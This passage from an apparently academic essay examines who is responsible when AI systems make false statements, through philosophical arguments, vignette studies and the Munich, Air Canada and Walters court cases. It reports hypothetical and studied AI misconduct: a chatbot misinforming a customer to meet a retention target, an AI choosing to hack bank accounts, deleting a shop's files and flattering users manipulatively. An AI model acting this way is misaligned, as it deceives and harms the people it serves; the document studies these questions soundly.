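Many philosophers think that learning machines create harms for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if she can know and control how it will behave.
2. The maker and the operator of a machine that learns can't predict its behaviour in particular situations, even in principle.
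3. The machine can't bear responsibility either.
4. So for some of the harm it does, nobody is responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns to shorten waiting times. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually perform well, but can't predict where it will send a lift on a given morning. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional concepts of responsibility can't bridge.

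Matthias had in mind machines that change their own rules while in operation. A typical chatbot doesn't fit that description, because its developer fixes its parameters before release, but nobody can predict each of its sentences. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant 2024) reports the most obvious reply, that the people who deploy such a system know it is unpredictable and could have used something else. Those who think there is a responsibility gap answer that refusing all unpredictable machines would mean losing their benefits, including better safety overall. Kant's rule about consequences offers a more moderate reply, which doesn't require giving up the machines. The deployer has to answer for unpredictable results if deploying the machine in that way was wrong, for example because the deployer skipped the tests. The gap then includes only harm that occurs although everyone met their obligations.

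Peter Königs argued in 2022 that responsibility gaps can arise but are nothing to worry about. Champagne (2025), in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, quotes him as saying that anyone whose negligent, reckless or malicious behaviour leads an autonomous system to cause harm "clearly is blameworthy". One of Champagne's two objections is that a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, just as there can't be a calamity that bothers nobody. This shows at most that every gap is regrettable, and leaves open how many there are and how serious they are.

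The other objection is Champagne's claim that a truly autonomous robot makes decisions with no causal link to its makers, so even a company run by saints would have no say in what it does. But he also holds that if a manufacturer had some input into a particular deed, the robot wasn't truly autonomous. By that standard, none of the loan cases involves a truly autonomous system. In each version, the reply depends on something a person did or failed to do, whether that is the missing schedule, the manager's line, the reward or the target. So Königs's view fits Maya's situation better, though this leaves open what we should say about robots that don't exist yet.

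Daniel Tigard goes further and denies that there is a gap at all. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, he argues that if we can trace responsibility to a human being, nothing is missing. If we can't, and the machine isn't a fitting target of blame, he thinks it was a mistake to demand that somebody be responsible. That matches how Kant treats accidents. Likewise, if nobody used Maya, no culprit is missing for the wrong she originally complained of.

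Vallor and Vierkant think the debate has focused on the wrong conditions, since people often lack knowledge and control of their own actions too. Their example is a doctor who misses a diagnosis and can't explain, even afterwards, why she judged as she did. Nobody doubts that she must answer to the patient. Suppose instead that the patient uploads his test results to an automated system, which makes the same mistake, while a medical professional checks only samples of its output. The professional works in a team with engineers and data scientists. None of them has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them owes him an answer. If one doctor had invented, built and deployed the system alone, she would clearly owe him one, even if she understood the error no better.

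So, on their account, no person stands in a relation of trust with the victim and is open to his anger or distress, an openness they call vulnerability. They describe an airline employee who faces stranded passengers but didn't cause the problem, can't see more than they can and has no power to fix it. The passengers know it would be unfair to be angry with the employee, who loses the chance to act responsibly in a situation that calls for it. If Maya telephones the lender, she may well reach someone in the same position.

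Their argument doesn't show that anyone used Maya, but it explains why she may still be dissatisfied after learning that nobody did. They also point out that people can owe an answer without being to blame. If I borrow a friend's car and a passing driver scrapes it while it is properly parked, I should explain what happened and help with the police report. Similarly, a lender that took every reasonable precaution still owes Maya an explanation and a correction, and probably her money back.

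### Whether a company can have a maxim that no employee holds

So far, the maxims have belonged to individual managers and to developers treated as if they were individuals. In a large company, it may be impossible to find anybody with the relevant maxim. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in their book *Group Agency* (2011) that a group can be an agent with judgements that aren't simply those of its members. One of their main reasons is what happens when people vote on the grounds for a decision.

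Suppose that three directors must decide whether to release the chatbot. They agree that they should release it only if it will keep customers, its answers about fees are accurate enough, and customers can easily reach a person. They vote as follows:

| | Keeps customers | Accurate enough | Easy to reach a person | So release it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | No |
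| Carla | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every director opposes the release, but each of the three grounds has majority support. If the company decides by voting on the grounds, it releases the chatbot for a combination of reasons that no director accepts. List and Pettit think that groups often need procedures of this kind to keep their decisions consistent with the reasons they have given.

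The directors' principle is harmless, but a worse one could emerge in a similar way. Suppose the sales department sets the target, another department closes the telephone line to save money, and the lawyers keep the error rate out of the notice. Together, these decisions leave customers with false beliefs they can't easily correct, and the company profits. No employee has the maxim of keeping customers in ignorance. To decide whether the company has it, we can ask, as we would about a person, what it would do if the facts were different or if it learned of them. If a few complaints would lead it to reopen the telephone line, it doesn't have the maxim. If the complaints go to a committee that considers only how many customers stay, and the committee changes nothing, the company is keeping the arrangement because it is profitable. By then, though, the committee members probably hold the maxim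 too, so cases in which only the company holds it are likely to be rare.

A strict Kantian might deny that a company can hold a maxim at all, since it can't reflect or give itself a law except through the people who work there. Kant doesn't clearly support this view, because he calls the state a "moral person" in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795). A more pressing worry is that if procedures are enough to give a company maxims, they might be enough for a chatbot. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* reports that List himself has suggested treating some AI systems like group agents that can bear a form of responsibility. The best answer is probably that a company's procedures are carried out by people who can recognize a moral reason and refuse to go along, while a chatbot's computation isn't. A company's ability to have maxims then depends on its employees' ability to have them.

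### Verdicts on the four loan cases

The table gives a verdict for each version of Maya's story on Kleingeld's reading, which requires a maxim, and on a second reading, which requires only a goal and draws partly on Kerstein and on Bentzen and Lindner. On the second reading, the verdict depends on whether the falsehood came about because it served a goal that Maya hadn't agreed to serve, and on whose goal that was.

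| Case | Who uses Maya merely as a means, if a maxim is required | Who does so, if a goal is enough | What other wrong remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Nobody, unless someone at the lender noticed the error and left it because it paid, or culpably ignored the evidence | Nobody, unless someone left the error in place because it paid | Fault (*culpa*), if the lender failed to take the care it owed. If it took that care, the error is an accident, but it still owes her a correction |
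| Instruction | The manager who wrote the line | The manager | The untruth itself, and the complicity of staff who knowingly installed the line |
| Training | The developer, if it had no commitment against keeping customers by misinforming them | The developer, because its reward selected the false replies. The chatbot has a habit but no goal | Fault in not checking what the reward encouraged, and perhaps in the lender's failure to test the product |
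| Target | The manager who set the target, if he wanted or would have accepted customers kept by falsehoods | The chatbot, if the target counts as its own goal. If not, the manager whose target it was | Fault in setting the target without testing the replies, and neglect if nobody acts on the engineers' findings |

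## Whom people blame when a machine says something false

Most people who get a false answer from a chatbot will judge it by their everyday ideas of lying and blame. Researchers study these ideas mainly by asking volunteers to read short invented stories, called vignettes, and rate the characters in them.

### A robot receptionist who lies

For *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) recruited 399 people in the United States through an online work platform. He had registered his plan and exclusion rules in advance, and 333 participants remained after he removed those who failed checks. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist, who knows that the manager does paperwork on Monday afternoons and doesn't want to be disturbed. When a guest asks to see her, Ken thinks she is in her office but says she is not in the hotel.

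Each participant read one of four versions. Ken was either an experienced employee or an advanced AI robot that can make its own decisions. The manager was either in her office or had gone out without Ken's knowledge, which made his statement accidentally true. The table shows how many participants answered yes when asked whether Ken lied:

| | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | 92% | 92% |
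| The statement is accidentally true | 75% | 64% |

The gap in the second row is small enough to be due to chance. In all four versions, about three in four participants or more thought that Ken intended to deceive the guest. They attributed this intention to the robot about as often as to the human when the statement was false, and somewhat less often when it was accidentally true. On a scale from 1 (no blame) to 7 (a lot of blame), average blame was almost the same for the robot and the human. Participants blamed both less when the statement turned out to be true.

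When the statement was false, roughly 10% more participants said that Ken lied than said that he intended to deceive. So some people seem to use "lie" without requiring an intention to deceive, as Sorensen and Proops think Kant eventually did. Most participants also agreed with Kant that a true statement can be a lie if the speaker believes it is false.

This is an early result about imagined robots, from before chatbots like ChatGPT were in wide use, and Kneer calls for replications in other settings. Participants were also told what the robot "knows" and "thinks", which are the hardest things to establish about Maya's chatbot. Kneer asked them to rate only Ken's blame, so someone who gave the robot a 5 might have given the hotel, or the company that built the robot, a 7 if asked.

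### Who else is deceiving

Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024), in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, did ask about other people. Their 498 participants each read one of three vignettes:

- A care robot tells a woman with late-stage Alzheimer's that her husband will be home soon. He died three years ago.
- A cleaning robot in a rented holiday home secretly records video of a guest.
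- A robot working in a shop complains that it will be sore tomorrow, though it can't feel anything.

Participants said whether the robot's behaviour was deceptive, and rated how deceptive it was (0 to 100) and how much they approved of it (−100 to 100).

| Vignette | Answered "yes, deceptive" | Average deceptiveness | Average approval | Named nobody else as deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer about the husband | 55% | 62 | 23 | 79% |
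| Secret recording | 73% | 78 | −75 | 20% |
| Pretended soreness | 55% | 60 | −39 | 75% |

Differences between the vignettes accounted for about 35% of the variation in approval but only about 6% of the variation in deceptiveness ratings. The false answer about the husband was the only behaviour that participants approved of on average, and many justified it as a way to protect the woman from harm or grief. Kant would not have accepted this defence, since he held that lying is wrong even to a murderer at the door.

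The last column comes from an open question about whether anyone else in the scenario had "engaged in deceptive behaviors". This is different from blame, since a participant could blame the robot's makers for the false answer without thinking they had deceived anybody. Whom people named depended heavily on the vignette. For the secret recording, 111 named the owner or manager of the house and only 16 named the programmer or maker. For the false answer, 36 named a programmer or developer. Rosero and colleagues write in their summary that people saw the hidden recording as coming more from the robot's designers than from the robot, but these counts point to the owner.

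The owner is an obvious suspect because the recordings are useful to him. The lender's manager in the instruction case is in a similar position because he gains from Maya's false belief. But nobody in the Alzheimer's vignette obviously profits from the falsehood.

### Dividing blame among the machine, its user and its developer

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments, each with 50 to about 160 people from the UK and the US. The vignettes are about theft rather than false statements. An AI system hacks into bank accounts, and participants rate from 0 to 100 how much each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserves and how well it could have foreseen the outcome.

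In the first experiment, a user asks the AI to make money and the AI chooses hacking by itself. Participants gave the AI an average of 78 for blame and the user 45, a fairly large difference (about two-thirds of a standard deviation). The second experiment varied how much the AI decided:

| What the AI decides | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the user orders the hacking | 47 | 87 |
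| The means: the user asks only for money | 74 | 50 |
| The goal and the means | 73 | 49 |

The first row resembles Maya's instruction case and the second resembles her target case. If people judge falsehoods as they judge hacking, they will mostly blame the manager who wrote the line about free pauses in the instruction case, and the chatbot that came up with the falsehood in pursuit of a target in the other. The Kantian question about the target case is whether the chatbot adopted its target as an end. A similar distinction, whether the AI also chose its own goal, hardly changed how much these participants blamed it.

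In the third experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. A person who chose to hack after a request for money received a blame score of 94, compared with 74 for an AI. A person who followed an explicit order to hack received 87, compared with 47 for an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a human is free to refuse an order, whereas an AI tool is under its user's control. Similar reasoning supports the view that the human clerk adopts the retention target and the chatbot may not.

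The fourth experiment added the AI's developer. In one version, the developer had found before release that the system could attack banks and released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants gave the developer a strong causal role in both versions, and their ratings of its causal role and blame hardly differed between them. Adding the developer lowered the ratings of the user, most clearly when the user had only asked for money, but had little effect on the ratings of the AI.

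In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that plans and a tool that carries out the plan. Average blame for the user who had asked only for money fell from 50 to 28, although he did exactly what he had done before. People's ratings of one party evidently depend on how many other parties are in the story, even though they could rate each party as high as they liked. This is a reason for some caution about all these numbers.

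Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado (2025), in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, found a more even division of blame. Their 298 participants read a vignette about a patient who harms herself after talking to either an AI or a human therapist. Participants blamed the two therapists about equally. They also blamed the AI's developer about as much as the AI, however caringly it had responded. But when a human therapist responded coldly, they blamed him much more than the person who had trained him. People seem readier to extend blame from a machine to its maker than from an employee to his trainer.

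### Wrong answers from chatbots

Of these experiments, the one in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is closest to Maya's error case. In one scenario, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and she arrives to find the restaurant closed. Participants rank the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI system from most to least responsible. The final sample was 815 people in the United States.

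Hou and colleagues tested whether describing AI in human terms changes such judgements. Participants ranked the parties by responsibility in several scenarios, read seven or eight pages about AI, and then ranked them again in similar scenarios. Some read that nobody understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read a version about the mechanisms behind the models. The evidence favoured no difference between the wordings for all three responsibility rankings, across the two kinds of technology described. Reading warnings about catastrophic risks from AI changed another group's views on AI's effect on society, but the evidence favoured little or no change in their rankings of users and developers.

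So a single reading session seems to change people's views about responsibility fairly little. The design is less useful for Maya's purposes because participants couldn't rank two parties equally. It also combined developer and deployer into one option, so the rankings can't show whether people would hold the restaurant or the company that trained the model responsible.

Smaller studies give some of people's reasons. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative chatbot behaviour, reports that in a scenario about simulated authority, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the language model and 2 the user. When the chatbot flattered the user excessively, six held the user responsible, and one explained that users "just blindly trust" it. Some participants thought the company used notices about possible errors to try to deflect blame, much as Boyd suspects. In *Perceptions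 of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), some participants in every scenario found fault with the person talking to the AI, often for not understanding its limits or not walking away. Others blamed the programmer. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of how chatbots should apologize for errors, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company.

### What happens to the machine's share

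If people blame a machine that can't pay compensation or answer for itself, someone else has to bear its share of the blame. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide 100% of the fault in each of two scenarios among a victim, the AI's user, its deployer and the AI itself. The scenarios included a leaked manuscript and an AI that deleted a shop's files, but none was about a false statement by an AI.

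Among participants who passed the checks, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one scenario. The researchers then explained that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked for a new division. Three jurors who had given identical first answers for the manuscript revised them differently:

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer of all three | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
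| First juror, revised | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second juror, revised | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Third juror, revised | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The first juror gave the AI's whole share of the blame to the deployer. The second divided it among the deployer, the user and the victim in proportion to the blame he had already given them. The third gave the victim and the user more than their proportional shares and the deployer less. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "blame leakage" for fault that moves from the AI to the victim or the user. It occurred in 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI when measured against the first juror's method, and in 27% when measured against the second's. The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame towards the victim, because the second juror's method only rescales the earlier answer.

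Even 27% should worry Maya. The victim and the user are different people in these scenarios, but Maya is both, so blame shifted to either one would fall on her.

### Where the results agree and conflict

The findings suggest that people who call a machine a liar can also hold humans responsible. Most of Kneer's participants called the robot a liar, while Qiao and colleagues' participants blamed a developer as much as its AI. These results are compatible, since a mother can blame her son for lying and his older brother for putting him up to it. But they come from different people judging different stories. Kneer worries that people who blame robots for lying may be too lenient towards humans who use robots for deceptive marketing or political smears. Carro and Lagnado's results give that worry some support when the human asks only for an innocent result, but hardly any when he orders the wrongdoing.

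The studies disagree about whether people blame machines as much as humans. Kneer found little difference, as did Qiao and colleagues, while Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed humans more for the same act. In *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025), the answer changed between two versions of a story in which an assistant deliberately installs malicious software at work as an excuse for falling behind. When the story called the assistant a chatbot, participants judged it more harshly than a human assistant. When the story called it an AI and gave it a name, they judged it less harshly than a human with the same name. Small changes in wording may therefore explain some of the disagreement. The kind of wrong may matter too, since a receptionist's fib is much less serious than theft and leaves less room for ratings to differ.

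The evidence is also mixed on whether people blame machines because they see minds in them. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study in which seeing a mind in an AI led people to blame the AI more and the human involved less. Nguyen and colleagues found at most a weak correlation between how much fault jurors assigned to the AI and how far they thought the AI systems they used could plan (0.12) or feel (0.11). But the jurors may have thought differently about the AI systems in the stories than about the ones they used.

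### What surveys can tell a Kantian

Kant thought that ordinary people already know a good deal about duty, and he begins the *Groundwork* from that knowledge, so a Kantian has some reason to care what people think. If hardly anyone had called the receptionist's accidentally true statement a lie, that would have counted against Kant's definition as an account of the ordinary concept. But he didn't think majority approval could make a maxim permissible. So people's approval of the care robot's false answer doesn't refute his view, though it may make the view harder to accept.

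Surveys are much weaker evidence about whether a machine has an end. Kneer's participants judged a robot that, by stipulation, thought one thing and said another. Nearly everyone would agree that the wolf in *Little Red Riding Hood* lies to the girl and intends to eat her, which shows that they understand lying but isn't evidence about real wolves. Similarly, Kneer's experiment supports the claim that people would call a machine a liar if it thought its statement was false, but it is disputed whether the lender's chatbot thinks anything.

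Kneer argues that how people view and treat robots depends on the ordinary understanding of minds, regardless of what demanding philosophical theories imply. He also cites experiments in which participants could choose to say that an AI had "knowledge" only in scare quotes, and most declined. This suggests that they meant the word literally, but they could still have been mistaken about what the AI knew.

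The engineers' reruns are better evidence than a survey even on Dennett's view of the mind. Someone who shares that view might object that there is no further fact for people to be mistaken about, but a survey records only how many people are inclined to treat the chatbot as wanting something.

A survey could test a different claim, about what people ordinarily mean by using someone. Kneer's five questions don't cover whether Ken used the guest. Researchers could give people the four versions of Maya's story, explain how each false reply came about, and ask separately whether the chatbot used her, whether anyone else did, and how much blame each party deserves. If most people said the chatbot used her even in the error case, the ordinary idea would be broader than Kleingeld's definition. Kleingeld could accept that result, because she set out to explain what Kant meant.

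People's willingness to attribute purposes to machines also varies with the subject. In another experiment that Kneer describes, participants accepted that a painting by an AI system could be art, but were unwilling to say that the system had wanted to make a painting, or even that it had made one intentionally.

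## Whom courts hold liable for false AI statements

If Maya sued over the fee, she would have to sue a company, because a chatbot has no money and can't appear in court. A judge would then have to decide whether a sentence that no employee wrote counts as that company's statement. Judges in Germany, Canada and the United States have faced versions of this question. The claimants in those cases complained of lost money or damaged reputations, and none had to show that anyone had used them.

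### The Munich ruling against Google

Google's German search page often opens with an AI overview, a text that a model writes from web pages related to the search. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held Google liable for false claims in two of these overviews (case 26 O 869/26).

The claimants were a Munich publishing house, which sells books and magazines through its online shop Verlagshaus24, and a subsidiary that publishes under the name GeraMond. In January 2026, someone searched for the shop's name with *Betrugsmasche* ("scam"), a word that Google's autocomplete suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It listed subscription traps, demands for money from customers who had already paid, and frequent changes of name, and it advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, the overview for another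 search added invoices for "Premium Gold" packages after phone calls that many people couldn't remember. The first source cited, a law firm's warning about another company, didn't mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers complained on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. A search on 10 February still produced much the same text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

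In court, Google argued that it was at most an "indirect interferer", the German legal term for someone who contributes to an infringement by others. A search engine in that position has to act only when it learns of an obvious violation. Google said that the overview merely displayed other people's information automatically, and that the complaint hadn't revealed an obvious violation. It also cited reviews by customers who complained about undelivered subscriptions and unfriendly service.

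The court held that Google was a direct interferer because the overview was Google's own content. An ordinary results page lists links, whereas the overview answered the question with "Yes", arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice. None of the linked pages connected the publishers with the other company, so that claim first appeared in the overview. The court attributed the results to Google because Google had introduced the system and only Google could influence its algorithms.

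Germany's Federal Court of Justice had ruled in 2018 that search engines needn't check pages in advance. It reasoned that people can't make sensible use of the internet without search engines, and that search engines usually have no contact with the people who wrote the pages they list. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to Google's AI overviews. People can find pages through ordinary links without an overview, and Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone.

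The judges also pointed out that the publishers couldn't have sued the people who wrote the linked pages, since they had never made the claims. If Google had to answer only for obvious violations, people in the publishers' position would often have nobody to sue. Tigard, who denies that there is a responsibility gap, might accept that result, but the court treated the lack of another defendant as a reason to hold Google liable. That is a good reason for a legal rule, since somebody has to be able to stop the false claims, but it isn't evidence that anyone at Google was the author of the claims in Kant's sense.

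When the court weighed the publishers' reputation against Google's freedom of expression, it gave Google's freedom of expression less weight, partly because an algorithm had produced the opinion at issue and it didn't express a conviction anyone had formed. The court therefore attributed to Google a statement that, as far as the judgment shows, nobody there had believed, doubted or even read. Kant's liar declares the opposite of what he thinks, but here there was no thought to contradict. The court also didn't ask what anyone intended the words to mean, because German courts interpret a statement by what an unbiased and reasonable audience would understand.

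Boyd discusses the case as one about a notice that AI can make mistakes, but the defence recorded in the judgment is somewhat different. Google argued that readers could follow the links and generally know not to trust AI text blindly. The court found that the overview itself gave no hint that it might be unreliable. It accepted that readers could check the claims, but held that this doesn't normally remove liability for a false statement. Courts apply the same rule to newspaper headlines, to protect the people described on front pages, which many passers-by read without opening the paper. The judges added that the overview would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. They didn't have to decide what a prominent warning would have changed.

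The court granted an interim injunction, a temporary order that protects a claimant before any full trial. It forbids Google to repeat eight claims about the publishing house and seven about its subsidiary, and it isn't limited to Germany. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000 or up to six months' detention for Google's managers. The court refused two of the publishers' requests. One was to ban a claim that they worked with a particular debt collector. The court didn't think this claim damaging enough to make Google prove it, and the publishers hadn't shown that it was false. The other was to ban a sentence about selling subscriptions dishonestly, which the court regarded as a conclusion readers might draw, not something the overviews contained.

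The publishers supplied a sworn statement that they had no connection with the other company, but the court treated several of the other claims, such as the one about ignored letters, as untrue because they were damaging and Google hadn't shown that they were true. That is a sensible way to allocate the burden of proof, but it leaves open whether any customer's letters were in fact ignored.

Google told The Decoder on 11 June that it was reviewing the decision, which was "not yet final" (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). The trade site Xpert.Digital quotes a statement, presumably Google's, announcing a plan to appeal. In July, the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert listed the injunction as in force in its entry *Germany*. This is expected, because such orders take effect before they are final.

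Other German courts have reached related results on different legal grounds. Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, reports that a Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that competition law could make a company liable for AI overviews. In the same month, a Hamburg court applied the law protecting reputation to a chatbot's fabrication. In May 2026, a higher court in Hamm based similar liability on the law of unfair competition and allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, which could settle the question nationally. Vetrugno thinks the courts are converging on the idea that whoever controls a system must answer for its output. That is plausible, although the Frankfurt court accepted liability only in principle. Google's control is also weaker than the kind Matthias required for responsibility, since Google can change the algorithms but can't foresee each sentence.

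### Air Canada's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline offers reduced fares to people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. Its chatbot stated that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The same reply linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two tickets at the ordinary price and applied within a week of the first purchase, but Air Canada refused. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

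*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. The airline argued, without explaining why, that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", an argument he called remarkable. He found that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it.

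Rivers treated the complaint as one of negligent misrepresentation, for which Moffatt had to show five things:

1. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently.
4. Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
5. The reliance caused a loss.

He found all five. The airline owed a duty because it was selling Moffatt a service. The reliance was reasonable because a customer has no reason to think that one part of a website is accurate and another isn't, or to check one against the other. Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees. (His own figures for fares and taxes actually give damages of $670.88, so two slips in addition cost Moffatt $20.)

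His reasoning on the third point, negligence, is thin. He found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate, but he didn't identify anything a careful airline would have done. In a message to a mailing list of private-law scholars, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. For a Kantian, the gap matters because a fault (*culpa*) is something a person did or neglected, and nobody established what that was here.

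Air Canada also gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. A language model may have invented the 90-day rule, or a simple program may have displayed a sentence that an employee wrote. We therefore can't say which of the loan cases Moffatt's resembles, but Rivers didn't need to know that to decide the claim.

If anyone at Air Canada used Moffatt, they more likely did so by refusing the refund than through the chatbot's false reply. By February 2023, an employee knew that the chatbot had misled a grieving passenger, and the airline still kept the difference in price. By Kleingeld's standard, Moffatt never genuinely consented to paying the full fare. But the staff may have sincerely believed that the linked page justified the refusal, and the tribunal's decision doesn't show otherwise.

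### The case that OpenAI won

In 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an American gun-rights organisation. The reply falsely stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) describes the suit as apparently the first of its kind.

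According to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI* (2024), OpenAI called ChatGPT "a private drafting tool" and cited terms of use that give users the rights to its output and make them responsible for it. On this view, the false sentence was Riehl's draft, and OpenAI had published nothing. The court declined to dismiss the case in January 2024. Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, on three other grounds.

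Cason concluded first that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the reply as stating "actual facts" without trying to verify it, so it had no defamatory meaning. Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things, and he had seen repeated warnings. The lawsuit was also too recent for the version he was using to have information about it. Within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was false.

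The second ground was fault. To prove negligence, the ordinary standard, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. He argued instead that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would produce falsehoods. Cason replied that such a rule would make developers liable for every mistake "no matter the care" they took (quoted in Goldman 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). Because Walters was a public figure, he also had to meet the stricter standard of actual malice, which means publishing a statement while knowing that it is false or recklessly ignoring whether it is.

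Walters thought OpenAI's own warnings proved this. In Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, he says it is hard to imagine a defendant more aware of circulating false information. But OpenAI knew only that some replies would be false, not that this one would be. According to the order, as quoted by the American think tank AEI, Walters had no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known Riehl's output "would probably be false". Similarly, a lender can know its chatbot's error rate without knowing that the chatbot's answer to Maya is false.

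The third ground was that Walters admitted he had suffered no damage. He also couldn't claim punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, because he had never asked OpenAI for a retraction.

The ruling is weaker evidence of OpenAI's carefulness than it may appear. OpenAI's own expert said the company had made great efforts to reduce hallucinations, and Cason accepted this because Walters didn't try to rebut it. Goldman, who thinks the lawsuit was terrible, warns that the ruling therefore offers only limited guidance. He also points out that a company as large as OpenAI effectively sets the industry standard by which a court would judge its care.

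### Warnings and what readers believe

The rulings in Munich and Georgia seem to conflict, since the argument that readers should check failed for Google, while a similar one helped OpenAI. The evidence partly explains the difference. Riehl had seen warnings and didn't believe the reply, whereas the AI overview was self-contained and carried no warning. The claimants also sought different remedies. The publishers asked for an order stopping the claims, which German law grants against an interferer without requiring fault. Damages under the same part of the civil code would have required them to show intent or negligence. Walters sued for damages, so fault was central to his case.

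It isn't clear how much the warnings in Georgia mattered apart from Riehl's own knowledge. Goldman says that if disclaimers alone could defeat a defamation claim, there would be little point in suing. Tedone (2026), in *AI, one year on*, doubts that courts will always give warnings so much weight, because people may take replies as factual more often as the systems become more accurate and familiar. She also notes that a claimant in England might lose on similar facts because defamation law there requires serious harm to reputation, which is hard to show when the only reader didn't believe the statement.

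Maya's situation is much closer to Moffatt's than to Riehl's. She asked the lender about its own charges, had no special knowledge of chatbots and acted on the answer. Rivers's reasoning would still favour her even if the lender published the correct fee on another page.

The reader's belief matters in defamation law because the law protects reputations, and a claim that nobody believes does them little damage. Kant's test for lying concerns the speaker, so Riehl's disbelief could help OpenAI in court but would not be evidence about anyone's maxim.

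### Who sued and who was misled

A false statement about someone can wrong both the person it describes and the person who believes it. In these cases, the claimant was usually the person described.

| | Munich | Air Canada | Walters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who complained | The publishers described in the text | The passenger who relied on the reply | The man described in the reply |
| Whether the reader believed it | Not at issue, and no reader was a party | Yes | No |
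| What the claim depended on | Whether the overview was Google's own unlawful statement | Carelessness, reasonable reliance and loss | Defamatory meaning, fault and damages |
| Whether anyone had to intend a falsehood | No | No | No, but actual malice required knowledge or recklessness |
| Result | Interim injunction against Google | The airline paid damages | OpenAI won |

The overview defamed the Munich publishers and may have misled people who searched for them. Someone may have decided not to order a railway magazine after reading it, but she was not a party to the case, and the injunction only makes her less likely to read the same claims again. If Google had used anyone through the overview, it would most likely have been these readers, whom the judges had no occasion to consider.

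The publishers are in much the same position as Mr Osei, the competitor's adviser whom the lender's chatbot falsely accuses of fraud. Nothing in the judgment suggests that Google wanted people to think badly of them, or that it gained from the false claims. Apart from the claims themselves, their strongest complaint is about the three weeks after 2 February, when they had reported the problem and Google first directed them to a form and then asked for more details. That resembles neglect more than use. The judgment doesn't describe what Google's staff did with the complaint, so even the charge of neglect is uncertain.

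Walters was also the person described, but the reader wasn't misled for long, if at all. Only Moffatt both believed the false statement and sued over it, so the Canadian decision is the best legal comparison for Maya, even though it comes from the lowest-ranking body of the three.

### What liability shows about use

The Munich court's injunction against Google didn't depend on fault. It would have been at least as justified if the court had learned that a Google manager ordered the false claims about the publishers to please an advertiser. On the court's main reasoning, Google would also have been a direct interferer if it had taken every possible precaution and the claims had appeared by freak accident. The judges did consider requiring Google to check claims only after someone complains, but they didn't need to decide this because the publishers had complained. Since the verdict could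 be the same in both cases, it isn't evidence of whether Google acted deliberately or took every precaution.

The finding against Air Canada narrows the possibilities slightly more, because it requires carelessness. But a careless company may not want to mislead anybody, or it may have a manager who likes the chatbot's mistakes. The tribunal in Moffatt had no reason to investigate which was true.

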